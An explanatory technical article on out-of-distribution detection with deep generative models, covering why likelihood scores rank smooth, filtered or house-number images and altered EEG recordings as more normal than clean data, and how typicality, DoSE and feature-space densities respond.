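# Likelihood, typicality and DoSE scores for out-of-distribution detection with deep generative models

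## What a generative detector computes and how it is judged

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether a new input comes from the same distribution as a machine-learning system's training data. Inputs that do are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. Detection is needed because a neural network can be as confident on an input unlike anything in its training set as on a familiar one. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a handwritten-digit classifier given random noise assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

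One remedy is to train a separate neural network, called a deep generative model, to learn the distribution of the training data. These models are best known for generating images or sound, but many can also compute the log-likelihood of any input, which is the logarithm of the probability density that the trained model assigns to it. Log-likelihood is the oldest and simplest generative OOD score. Later scores use the same model: the typicality score compares an input's log-likelihood with the average for ID data, and density of states estimation (DoSE) checks several of the model's quantities at once. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) computes all three scores for electrical recordings of the brain, using one generative architecture.

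### The task, and density against probability

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, state the task in its usual form. A new observation comes from either the ID distribution or some OOD distribution, and the detector must decide which after training only on ID data. This restriction is realistic because nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong with a camera or a patient. It also guards against a problem described by Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, who warn that a detector trained on one set of OOD examples can be confidently wrong about another.

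For continuous inputs, the likelihood is a density, or probability per unit of volume, so it can exceed 1. A uniform distribution on an interval of length 0.1, for example, has density 10 everywhere on the interval. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) stress in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a density must be integrated over a region to give a probability. A region of very high density may therefore hold almost no probability if its volume is small enough. In high dimensions, volumes easily become this small. Halving the side of a cube in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a small colour image, divides its volume by 2 to the power 3,072.

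Digital images add a complication, because their pixel values are integers from 0 to 255. A continuous model could put ever narrower spikes on the integers and raise its likelihood without limit. The standard cure is to add uniform noise u between 0 and 1 to every pixel value, a step known as dequantisation. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, show why this works. Let Q(x) be the probability that the model places on the unit cube belonging to the integer image x. Jensen's inequality then gives

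E[log p(x + u)] ≤ log Q(x),

so the average log-density on noisy images is a lower bound on the log-probability of the original image. No probability exceeds 1, so the spikes no longer pay.

### How each model family gives a log-likelihood

Autoregressive models, such as PixelCNN for images, put the D values of an input in a fixed order and predict each from those before it. The chain rule of probability turns the predictions into an exact log-likelihood:

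log p(x) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

A variational autoencoder (VAE) explains each input by a latent variable z, a short hidden code with a simple prior distribution p(z). Its exact likelihood would need an integral over every possible code. Instead an encoder network proposes likely codes, q(z | x), and the model reports a bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where the expectation runs over the proposed codes. The first term measures how well the codes reconstruct the input. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the proposal departs from the prior. The gap between bound and truth depends on how good the encoder's proposal is for that particular x, and nothing forces the encoder to be good on inputs it never met in training. A VAE's score can thus mix two things, a low density and a loose bound.

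Normalising flows avoid the bound. A flow is an invertible network f that maps an input x to a point z = f(x) of the same dimension, and training makes the mapped data look like standard Gaussian noise. With J the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, the change-of-variables formula is

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J|.

The second term accounts for stretching. If f(x) = 2x in one dimension, the data are half as wide as the noise and so twice as dense, and the term adds log 2. The determinant of a general network would take a lot of computation, so flows use layers whose determinants are easy to compute. Glow, the flow used in most of the early OOD experiments, has coupling layers that leave half of the coordinates unchanged and scale and shift the other half by amounts computed from the first. The log-determinant of each coupling layer is then the sum of the log-scales.

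Continuous normalising flows replace the stack of layers with a velocity field v that carries noise at time 0 to data at time 1. Density falls wherever the field spreads points apart, at a rate given by the divergence of v. Adding up the effect along the path gives

log p(x) = log p(z) − ∫₀¹ div v(xₜ, t) dt.

To score an input x, a numerical solver follows the path backwards from x to its latent noise z and adds up the divergence along the way. Most current models of this kind learn v by flow matching, which draws a noise sample Z and a data point X, picks a random point (1 − t)Z + tX on the straight line between them, and trains the network to output X − Z at that point. The training objective does not include the likelihood. Computing it afterwards took Bomatter and colleagues about six minutes of GPU time per thousand 32 × 32 images.

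*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) leaves generative adversarial networks out of the comparison because their likelihood is hard even to approximate.

Log-likelihoods of images run to thousands, so researchers usually quote bits per dimension, −log p(x) / (D ln 2) with natural logarithms. Lower values mean higher likelihood. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) explains the unit as the number of bits that a compression scheme built on the model would need for each colour value. Nalisnick's Glow model averages 3.464 bits per dimension on test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, or about 10,600 bits per image. For an image of this size, a difference of 0.1 bits per dimension changes the density by a factor of 2^307. The score also depends on whether the likelihood is discrete or continuous.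 When *PixelCNN++* (2017) replaced a discrete likelihood with a continuous one with added noise, and kept the other settings, the result on CIFAR-10 went from 2.92 to 3.11. Scores are therefore much more comparable between inputs to one model than between models.

### Bishop's rule and the two-sided alternative

The classic rule for turning a density into a decision is a one-sided threshold. It comes from Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, which concerned networks that monitor oil flow in pipelines. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) formalize the rule in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. The detector accepts x if p(x) > λ and flags it otherwise, with λ chosen so that the accepted region holds a fixed share of the probability, such as 95%.

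Le Lan and Dinh point out that the share of the distribution to accept does not determine the accepted region, since infinitely many regions hold 95% of any continuous distribution. For a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, a detector could accept everything below 1.645, or everything outside an interval of width 0.125 centered on zero. Bishop's rule gives the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, which is the shortest region holding 95%. This choice is optimal if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the input space, because the smallest accepted region then lets the fewest of them through, but it need not be optimal if they cluster.

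Morningstar and colleagues report that, in the original demonstration, a model trained on four classes of data detected inputs from a fifth, with each input described by 16 features. They add that this success may have been a coincidence or may have depended on the low dimension. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, still describes OOD detection with flows as based on the expectation behind the rule, that OOD data will get lower density, and then lists reasons why they may not.

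A two-sided rule also flags inputs whose density is too high. It accepts x only if −log p(x) lies within some distance ε of its average over ID data. At the 95% level, the two rules accept the same interval on the one-dimensional Gaussian, but they differ in 3,072 dimensions. There the squared distance of a Gaussian sample from the mean averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78, so sampling essentially never produces the mean, even though the density peaks there. The one-sided rule accepts the mean, while the two-sided rule flags it. Nalisnick and colleagues knew of no earlier density threshold that would flag an input for abnormally high density. Flagging such inputs matters because models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to their own training images.

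### AUROC and the choice of threshold

Papers on OOD detection mostly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. As Hendrycks and Gimpel note, the area is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

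Take five invented inputs, with bits per dimension as the OOD score, so that an unlikely input scores high.

| Input | Origin | OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| A | ID | 3.1 |
| B | ID | 3.5 |
| C | ID | 3.9 |
| D | OOD | 2.3 |
| E | OOD | 3.3 |

There are six pairs of one OOD and one ID input. D scores below all three ID inputs, and E scores above A only, so one pair in six is in the right order and the AUROC is 0.17. This is worse than guessing, but the score still carries information, because flipping its sign would raise the AUROC to 0.83. However, only someone with OOD examples would know to flip it. In experiments by Bomatter and colleagues, the likelihood of a model trained on CIFAR-10 has an AUROC of 0.105 against house numbers, while that of a model trained on house numbers has an AUROC of 0.980 against CIFAR-10. Flipping the sign would raise the first AUROC to 0.895 but lower the second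 to 0.020.

The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working detector needs a single threshold, which can be set with ID data alone. The user chooses a tolerable false positive rate, scores a held-out set of ID inputs, and places the threshold so that only that fraction of the scores lies above it. Morningstar and colleagues describe this step as choosing how many validation examples to discard. Bomatter and colleagues reserve 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for validation, so a 5% tolerance would put the threshold just below the 250 highest scores. The held-out set must be separate from the training set because an overfitted model gives its training images lower scores than new ID images.

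The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which Bomatter and colleagues use for their own score, bounds the error of an empirical distribution. It implies that when a threshold for a single score is set this way from 5,000 images, the actual false positive rate is, with 95% confidence, within 1.9 percentage points of the nominal 5%. There is no comparable bound on the number of OOD inputs missed, because that number depends on a distribution that nobody has sampled. In the five-input example, a threshold of 3.6 would falsely flag C and miss both OOD inputs.

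A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a usable detector when OOD inputs are rare, and Hendrycks and Gimpel caution against relying on it when the numbers of in-distribution and OOD inputs differ greatly. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector that flags every OOD input at a false positive rate of 5% still raises about fifty false alarms for each OOD input it detects.

### Standard image pairs and kinds of shift

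Real OOD data are by definition unavailable, so benchmarks use a second dataset instead. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as dogs, ships and trucks. Its usual counterpart is SVHN, which has digits from house numbers in Google Street View in the same format. CelebA has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, which experimenters shrink to match. CIFAR-100 differs from CIFAR-10 only in its classes, of which it has 100. The standard greyscale pair is FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) against MNIST (handwritten digits). Most of these pairs became well known when Nalisnick and colleagues showed that the likelihood fails on them, and they have remained the test cases since.

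The way images are resized can determine how well a detector scores. Bomatter and colleagues describe an experiment by Heng and colleagues with CIFAR-10 and CelebA, in which a diffusion-based detector scored an AUROC of 0.999 when the lower-resolution images were enlarged to match the others. The detector was picking up the blur from the enlargement, and its AUROC was only 0.502 when the higher-resolution images were shrunk instead.

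That episode shows why researchers distinguish two kinds of change. A semantic shift brings new classes or content, such as a face given to a model trained on animals and vehicles. A covariate shift changes how the same content is recorded or rendered. The usual examples of covariate shift come from CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 corruptions, including fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, to the CIFAR-10 test images without changing what they show. Most dataset pairs contain both kinds of shift. House numbers, for example, differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in subject but also have smoother surfaces and fewer colours, so a good AUROC on that pair does not reveal which difference the detector used. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is closer to a purely semantic test, and is harder for that reason. Whether a detector should flag a covariate shift depends on its purpose, since a foggy image may be a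 serious warning for a diagnostic system but a nuisance for a photo archive.

### Classifier scores

The main rivals to generative scores come from supervised classifiers, which need class labels for the ID data. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 ends in a softmax, a function that turns its outputs into ten probabilities adding up to 1. The simplest classifier score is the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Even when the MSP is far too high to trust as a probability, it tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs, and a detector needs only that difference. Hendrycks and Gimpel used it to obtain an AUROC of 0.95 for CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes. Other classifier scores use the network's internal features, such as their distance from the average features of each class. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes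 the MSP as a general-purpose baseline that is still not trivial to beat. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects three earlier studies in which the MSP had an AUROC between 0.899 and 0.918 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair on which the plain likelihood ranks inputs backwards.

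## Why smoothed and filtered inputs can score above clean ones

### The reversal and a first explanation

Nalisnick and colleagues found the reversed ranking while testing whether a generative model could screen a classifier's inputs. They trained a small version of Glow on one dataset and scored test images from another dataset of the same size. The table gives the average scores in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

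| Glow trained on | Its training images | ID test images | OOD test images | The same OOD images under a Glow trained on their own kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 1.262 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 2.057 |

Under a model trained on CIFAR-10, the house-number images in SVHN scored better than the CIFAR-10 test images by more than one bit per dimension. Their likelihood was almost as high as under a model trained on SVHN itself. Histograms showed that the whole distribution of OOD scores had shifted, so a few outliers cannot explain the averages. A Glow trained on CelebA also gave SVHN higher likelihoods than its own data. One trained on ImageNet did the same, by a wide margin for SVHN and a modest one for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same reversal. It occurred in only one direction, since Glow models trained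 on SVHN did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10, nor did those trained on MNIST to FashionMNIST.

Nalisnick and colleagues then ruled out several causes. The reversal was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models left the gap almost unchanged. The log-determinant term in Glow's log-likelihood could not fully explain the reversal either. It was clearly higher for house numbers, while the other term, the noise term log p(z), was slightly lower, as it should be. But house numbers still scored higher when the team rebuilt Glow with coupling layers that only shift their inputs, which makes the log-determinant the same for every image.

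Under the CIFAR-10 model, a uniform mid-grey image has 0.589 bits per dimension, far fewer than any real photograph in the table, while random pixels have 15.773.

Their explanation rests on a second-order expansion of the log-likelihood around the mean image. If the training data p* and the other dataset q have the same mean, then

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p\*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{H (Σ_q − Σ_p\*)},

where the Σs are the covariance matrices of the two datasets and H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the mean, which describes how sharply the density curves there. In the constant-volume Glow, the relevant curvature is negative whatever the network's weights, so the dataset with less variance gets the higher likelihood. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and variances summed over the 1,024 pixel positions, the three colour channels come to 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and to 61.9,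 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. In the words of Nalisnick and colleagues, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. This accounts for the one-way pattern, and it yields a prediction that they confirmed on both datasets: pulling pixel values towards mid-grey raises an image's likelihood.

They call the approximation crude. One of its simplifications, treating pixels as uncorrelated, matters a good deal here because it makes the result depend only on how much each pixel varies, not on whether neighbouring pixels vary together.

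### Likelihood follows compressed size

Low pixel variance does not fully explain why some inputs score highly. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, scored twelve datasets with Glow and PixelCNN++. In one dataset, each image is a single random colour. A uniformly random value between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, which comes to 85.3 over 1,024 positions, so these images vary more at each pixel than CIFAR-10 does. Yet they have the highest likelihood of all the datasets under a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, with an average log-likelihood per dimension of −0.25, compared with −1.19 for SVHN, −2.21 for the CIFAR-10 test images, −2.51 for traffic signs and −8.22 for random noise.

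Serrà and colleagues interpret this ordering as a ranking by complexity. To vary only complexity, they took images of random noise, averaged them over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels a side, and enlarged the results to full size. The likelihood rose with each increase in block size. But averaging over larger blocks also reduces the variance of the pixels, so the experiment doesn't vary complexity alone. The single-colour images are better evidence because their variance is high and they lack only detail.

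Serrà and colleagues measured complexity by the size of each image after lossless compression, for instance as a PNG file. Across all the datasets together, PNG size had a correlation of −0.94 with Glow's log-likelihood and −0.96 with PixelCNN++'s when the models were trained on CIFAR-10. When they were trained on FashionMNIST, the correlation was −0.77 for both. These correlations are partly due to the inclusion of extremes such as noise and plain colour. Still, Serrà and colleagues suggest that replacing the likelihood with file size would give almost the same result, and this is true for the house numbers in SVHN. Against CIFAR-10, PNG size alone has an AUROC of 0.077 for SVHN, while the likelihood has 0.083 with either model.

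Likelihood follows PNG file size less closely on other datasets. CelebA faces compress better than CIFAR-10 photographs, so PNG size gives an AUROC of 0.414, but Glow's likelihood gives 0.621. For traffic signs, the two figures are 0.356 and 0.609. The likelihood thus contains some information about familiarity beyond file size, and Serrà and colleagues try to isolate this information in their corrected score.

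### What a Gaussian signal predicts

A signal simple enough for pen and paper shows why detail should matter so much. Any image or recording is a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, and its coefficients give the strength of each pattern. Suppose that the D coefficients of the training data are independent Gaussians with mean zero, that coefficient i has variance sᵢ², and that the model has learned this distribution perfectly. Then

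log p(x) = −Σᵢ [xᵢ² / (2sᵢ²) + ½ log(2πsᵢ²)].

The second term in the brackets is the same for every input. The first averages ½ for clean data, because xᵢ² averages sᵢ². If some alteration changes the variance of one coefficient from s² to v, the expected log-density changes by

½ (1 − v/s²).

Multiplying the coefficient by a factor a gives v = a²s², so the change is +(1 − a²)/2. Adding independent noise of variance n gives v = s² + n, so the change is −n/(2s²). The formula of Nalisnick and colleagues has the same form when applied to each coefficient separately. For a Gaussian, the expansion is exact and the curvature is −1/s².

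Weakening a coefficient always raises the expected log-density, by at most half a nat (the unit of natural logarithms), and the gain does not depend on the coefficient's original strength. Erasing texture too faint to see therefore raises the log-density as much, per coefficient, as erasing the main shapes. Adding noise lowers the expected log-density, with no limit on the loss, and weak coefficients lose the most. With noise of variance n = 0.01, a coefficient of variance 1 loses 0.005 nats, while one of variance 0.0001 loses 50. Photographs have many weak coefficients because the power of natural images falls off with frequency roughly as a power law. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) uses this regularity to generate images faster. Blur removes the weak coefficients and noise swamps them, which fits the likelihood AUROCs of 0.20 for blur and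 1.00 for noise that Bomatter, Geary and Gouk report on corrupted CIFAR-10.

In a signal with 3,072 coefficients, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has values, setting half of them to zero raises the log-density by 1,536 × ½ = 768 nats. Among clean inputs, each coefficient contributes ½ to the variance of the log-density, so the standard deviation is √(3,072 × ½), or about 39 nats. The filtered input therefore scores almost 20 standard deviations above the clean average. A threshold on low likelihood would never flag it, and the AUROC would be 0 to many decimal places. This happens even though the model is perfect and would essentially never generate the filtered signal.

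Single-colour images also fit this explanation. Their only non-zero coefficients are the average levels of red, green and blue, and the other 3,069 are zero. Even if those three had ten times the expected variance, they would lower the log-likelihood by only 13.5 nats, while the zeros would raise it by about 1,535.

This Gaussian understates the gains possible in real image models, though. It allows no alteration to gain more than half a nat (0.72 bits) per dimension, but house numbers score 1.07 bits per dimension above the CIFAR-10 test images, and the plain grey image scores almost 2.9 above them. Something in real data must allow larger gains, and brain recordings give a clue to what it is.

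### Filtered and resampled brain recordings

In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Philipp Bomatter and Henry Gouk altered clean recordings in controlled ways, which makes their study a good test of the derivation. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Their main dataset, TUAB, comes from Temple University Hospital and covers more than 2,300 people. They kept 19 channels, filtered the signal to 1–50 Hz, sampled it 100 times a second and cut it into two-second segments of 3,800 values each. They trained a flow-matching model on the distribution of these segments, then tested whether its log-likelihood could separate clean test segments from altered copies.

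Three of the alterations remove part of the frequency range. A further high-pass filter weakens everything below 2, 4 or 8 Hz. A low-pass filter weakens everything above 45, 30 or 15 Hz. The third alteration imitates a mismatch in sampling rate, which Bomatter and Gouk describe as surprisingly common in practice. They resampled the signal to 125, 150 or 200 Hz and cropped it to the usual number of values, so a model trained at 100 Hz receives what is in effect a slowed-down signal. At 200 Hz, one second of recording fills the two-second window, a 10 Hz rhythm appears at 5 Hz, and nothing is left above 25 Hz.

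In the Gaussian signal, setting a coefficient to zero raises the log-likelihood by half a nat on average, however strong the coefficient was, so the likelihood should depend mainly on how much of the band is empty. The table lists the empty share of the 0 to 50 Hz range with the likelihood's AUROC on TUAB and on CAUEEG, a second dataset with 1,122 people from a hospital in Seoul. The shares are not from the study but are rough estimates from the filter settings, and they assume that each filter has a sharp cutoff.

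| Alteration | Share of band emptied (own arithmetic) | AUROC, TUAB | AUROC, CAUEEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-pass, 2 Hz | 2% | 0.475 | 0.455 |
| High-pass, 4 Hz | 6% | 0.445 | 0.408 |
| Low-pass, 45 Hz | 10% | 0.461 | 0.446 |
| High-pass, 8 Hz | 14% | 0.367 | 0.291 |
| Resampling, 125 Hz | 20% | 0.369 | 0.286 |
| Resampling, 150 Hz | 33% | 0.275 | 0.166 |
| Low-pass, 30 Hz | 40% | 0.246 | 0.186 |
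| Resampling, 200 Hz | 50% | 0.143 | 0.056 |
| Low-pass, 15 Hz | 70% | 0.016 | 0.007 |

Every value is below 0.5, so the altered segments tend to score as more normal than the clean ones, and more so as the damage increases. Three different operations fall almost on one curve. The two exceptions on TUAB both involve a high-pass filter that harms the ranking more than expected from its share. This may be because eye movements and slow drifts produce large low-frequency bursts, so removing those frequencies makes some segments score as much more normal.

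More training data did not fix the problem. Bomatter and Gouk enlarged the training set in steps, starting with 125 segments from 25 people, and the likelihood's AUROC for detecting 200 Hz resampling fell.

The effect is therefore in the predicted direction, but it is much smaller than predicted. With 3,800 independent coefficients, the standard deviation of the log-density would be about 44 nats. Emptying 10% of the band would raise the log-density by 190 nats and push the AUROC below 0.001, whereas the measured AUROC is 0.461.

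The account so far leaves out that real segments differ widely from one another. The strength of the rhythms varies between people, and a clenched jaw or a loose electrode can swamp them. Suppose that each segment is a Gaussian signal multiplied by its own amplitude c, and that the model has learned this too. A segment's thousands of values determine its c almost exactly, and its log-density is then close to a constant minus D log c. An amplitude 10% higher lowers the log-density by about 360 nats, eight times the earlier standard deviation. The log-densities of clean segments now spread so widely that a gain of 190 nats is hardly noticeable. Bomatter and Gouk's results fit this explanation, since their clean segments with the highest likelihood are completely flat and those with the lowest contain high-amplitude artefacts.

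The amended signal can also be checked against the table. Emptying a share f of the coefficients lowers the apparent amplitude of a segment and so raises its log-density by −(D/2) log(1 − f). If log c has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ among clean segments, the AUROC is approximately

Φ( log(1 − f) / (2√2 σ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The number of dimensions cancels out. With σ = 0.25, meaning that amplitudes typically differ by about a quarter, the formula gives 0.44 for a share of 10%, 0.38 for 20%, 0.28 for 33%, 0.24 for 40%, 0.16 for 50% and 0.04 for 70%. All of these are within about 0.03 of the TUAB results. The value of σ is a fit to those same results and not a measurement, so the evidence lies in the shape of the curve and not in any single number. The lower AUROCs on CAUEEG would follow if its recordings varied less.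 There is some independent support for this, because cross-dataset scores led Bomatter and Gouk to suggest that CAUEEG may cover only a part of TUAB's distribution.

Variation in amplitude also removes the ceiling of 0.72 bits. Once the log-density of a segment goes as −D log c, each halving of an input's contrast gains log 2 nats, or one bit, per dimension. Similarly, an image model trained on both busy and smooth photographs can predict the next pixel in a smooth region within a narrow range, and the narrower the range, the higher the density when the prediction is correct. Images of house numbers, which have large smooth areas, can therefore gain more than any fixed Gaussian would allow. For digital images, the gains stop when the range is one pixel level wide, because the added noise prevents anything narrower.

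### Why shuffled channels and changed references are caught

Two other alterations in the EEG study keep the full frequency range, and for these the likelihood tends to score altered recordings below clean ones, as originally hoped. Shuffling the order of the channels gave AUROCs on TUAB of 0.607 when two channels were swapped, 0.793 when half were moved and 0.823 when all were. Changing the reference, the voltage against which each channel is measured, gave AUROCs between 0.927 and 0.950. Bomatter and Gouk do not explain why these changes are easier to detect, but the same formula could explain it if the coefficients describe combinations of channels as well as frequencies.

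Neighbouring electrodes pick up nearly the same signal, so the difference between them is small. If two such channels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.95, their scaled sum, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, has variance 1.95, and their scaled difference, (x₁ − x₂)/√2, has variance 0.05. If an unrelated channel with the same variance replaces the second, both combinations have variance 1. On average, the log-likelihood of the sum rises by 0.24 nats because its variance has fallen, but that of the difference drops by 9.5 nats because its variance is now twenty times its value in the training data. No channel has become louder or rougher, and the total variance is unchanged, but shuffling has moved variance from a direction where the training data vary a lot to one where they barely vary. This lowers the likelihood as much as adding noise in that direction would. When only two of the 19 channels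 are swapped, most of the correlations between channels remain, which is why the result is a weak 0.607.

Re-referencing breaks an even tighter relation. The training recordings use an average reference, which subtracts the mean of all 19 channels at every moment, so the channels always sum to zero and the expected variance of their sum is zero. If the new reference is Cz, the electrode at the top of the head, the sum becomes −19 times the old signal at Cz. The Cz channel also goes flat, because it is subtracted from itself. The flat channel raises the likelihood, but by much less than the nonzero sum lowers it.

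A model that had learned the constraint exactly would give every re-referenced segment a density near zero and reach an AUROC of 1. The AUROC of 0.950 on TUAB suggests that the network learned the constraint only approximately, or that numerical error obscures it. The same change gave 0.992 on CAUEEG. The likelihood therefore detects covariate shifts that add variance in directions where the training data have little, but does worse than chance on shifts that don't.

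### What the most likely images look like

The density of a Gaussian signal is highest at its mean, where every coefficient is zero and there is no detail. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) searches for the corresponding images in diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step and are closely related to continuous flows. The method runs the usual process part of the way, then follows a deterministic path from the partly denoised image towards a highly probable completion. For Gaussian data, this path leads to the most probable completion, up to a small error. For real images it is an approximation, but on CIFAR-10, at every noise level tested, none of 512 ordinary completions had a higher likelihood than the one the method produced.

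If the switch comes early, while the image is still mostly noise, the completed image is blank. If it comes somewhat later, the image resembles a cartoon, with clear outlines and flat areas of colour, even though the training data contained no cartoons. Later still, the result is a blurred photograph. For a model of face photographs at 256 × 256 pixels, ordinary samples average 1.01 bits per dimension, while the most extreme set of high-density samples averages −4.01 (negative because the density exceeds 1). Karczewski and colleagues note that ordinary sampling never produces such images in practice.

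The Gaussian explains much of this sequence. Noise hides the weak, fine-scale coefficients first, so the stopping point determines which features are already settled, and the completion then sets the rest near their averages. But the Gaussian doesn't explain the cartoons, because a sharp outline needs large, aligned fine-scale coefficients, and nothing favours that combination in a signal whose coefficients are independent. Image models evidently assign high density to clean edges as well as to missing texture, so "smooth" only roughly describes what raises the likelihood.

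When Karczewski and colleagues applied six strengths of blur to test photographs of faces, the likelihood always rose, as expected, and stronger blur raised it more. Across the blurred and original images together, the likelihood had a 97% correlation with PNG size, a measure of how much information an image contains. Part of that correlation must come from the blur itself, since it changes both quantities. Karczewski and colleagues offer local intrinsic dimension as an explanation, meaning the number of independent ways in which an image could vary slightly and still look natural. A detailed image has many such ways, so its probability is spread over more directions and its density is lower. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that in diffusion models, the complexity of the input strongly affects the parts of the likelihood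 bound that come from low noise levels, where only fine detail is still undecided.

*Devil is in the Details* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025) found that higher density went with less detail even among ordinary samples. The samples came from a model trained on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, which works on a compressed representation of each picture. The correlation between negative log-density and PNG size reached 84%, but at a moderate noise level, not for the finished image. Likelihoods also differed by subject, with clearly separate distributions for foxes and whistles, so the spread among ID inputs comes partly from what they show.

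The same paper explains an older method of simplifying generated images, which shrinks the latent noise towards zero before turning it into an image. This removes detail but leaves the content roughly the same. Karczewski and colleagues derived a condition under which shrinking the noise must raise the image's density, and found that it held for 97% of noise samples in a CIFAR-10 model and all of them in the ImageNet model. The condition always holds for a Gaussian signal, because shrinking the noise by a factor a multiplies every coefficient by a and raises the log-density by (1 − a²)/2 nats per coefficient.

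## The case for the likelihood in a better model or feature space

All the failures described so far come from densities over raw pixels or voltages. Defenders of the likelihood conclude that Bishop's rule is sound but should not be applied to raw measurements. They instead fit the density to the internal features of a pretrained network, where inputs with similar content lie close together, and flag inputs whose features have low density.

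### When thresholding the density is optimal

Suppose ID inputs have density p and OOD inputs have density q. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, among all detectors with a given false positive rate, the one that flags x when q(x)/p(x) exceeds a threshold catches the most OOD inputs. If q has the same value c wherever p is positive, the ratio is c/p(x), so flagging inputs with a high ratio is the same as flagging inputs with a low density. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this to extend Bishop's argument. When q is constant in this way, thresholding p is optimal at every false positive rate, so no other score can have a higher AUROC.

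A uniform q is sufficient but not necessary, because the argument only needs q/p to fall as p rises. Suppose that q is proportional to p^β. Then

q(x)/p(x) ∝ p(x)^(β − 1).

When β is below 1, the OOD inputs are more spread out than the ID inputs, and flagging low density remains optimal. When β is above 1, they are more concentrated, and the best possible test flags high density. For the Gaussian signal in the previous section, doubling the contrast gives β = 1/4 and halving it gives β = 4, so flagging low density ranks inputs in the worst possible order when the OOD inputs are faded.

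Real OOD images, such as faces, house numbers and blurred photographs, are far from uniformly distributed. They fill a tiny part of pixel space and share much of their structure with ID images. Uniform draws from pixel space are random static, which Glow already detects easily.

Whether a distribution is uniform also depends on the coordinates. Image files store roughly the square root of light intensity. If OOD intensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, three quarters of the stored values fall in the upper half of the scale, so the same inputs are uniform in intensity but not in stored value. Changing coordinates multiplies p and q by the same factor at each point, which leaves their ratio unchanged but can reorder the values of p. The optimality result therefore supports using the density as a score only in coordinates where OOD inputs are spread suitably. Järve and colleagues conjecture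 that such coordinates always exist. They do exist for a single known OOD distribution with a density, but finding them requires knowing that distribution, and the detector is built without that knowledge.

Using a network's features therefore assumes that unfamiliar inputs are spread more evenly in feature space than in pixel space. Features also discard information, so even a perfect density model is optimal only among detectors that use the same features.

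### What a flow learns from pixels

The strongest evidence against computing the likelihood on pixels comes from *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020), which examines RealNVP, a predecessor of Glow that also uses coupling layers. A coupling layer with shift t and log-scale s turns a pixel x into (x + t)·exp(s). A larger s raises the likelihood directly, but it also magnifies whatever is left after the shift, and large outputs lower the likelihood through the Gaussian noise term. A large s therefore increases the likelihood overall only where −t predicts the pixel accurately.

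With the usual checkerboard mask, a coupling layer predicts each masked pixel from its immediate neighbours. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in almost any image, so this prediction also works on images unlike the training data. A small RealNVP trained only on clothing predicted the masked pixels of handwritten digits well. Its log-scales were largest in the background and in other patches of a single colour, which helps to explain why smooth images get such high likelihoods.

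Kirichenko and colleagues then had each layer predict one half of the image from the other half, so that it could not rely on neighbouring pixels. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but the next layers reconstructed their halves almost perfectly, even for digits. Since no network trained on clothing could infer the top of a digit from its bottom, the first layer must have encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this coupling layer co-adaptation.

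Blocking these shortcuts helped. One new arrangement forces information about a quarter of the image through several layers before it can return to that quarter. This made clothing score higher than digits on average and nearly closed the gap between faces and house numbers. Narrowing the networks that compute s and t to a bottleneck of 10 or 50 values also made clothing score higher than digits. For a model trained on faces, however, house numbers still scored slightly higher.

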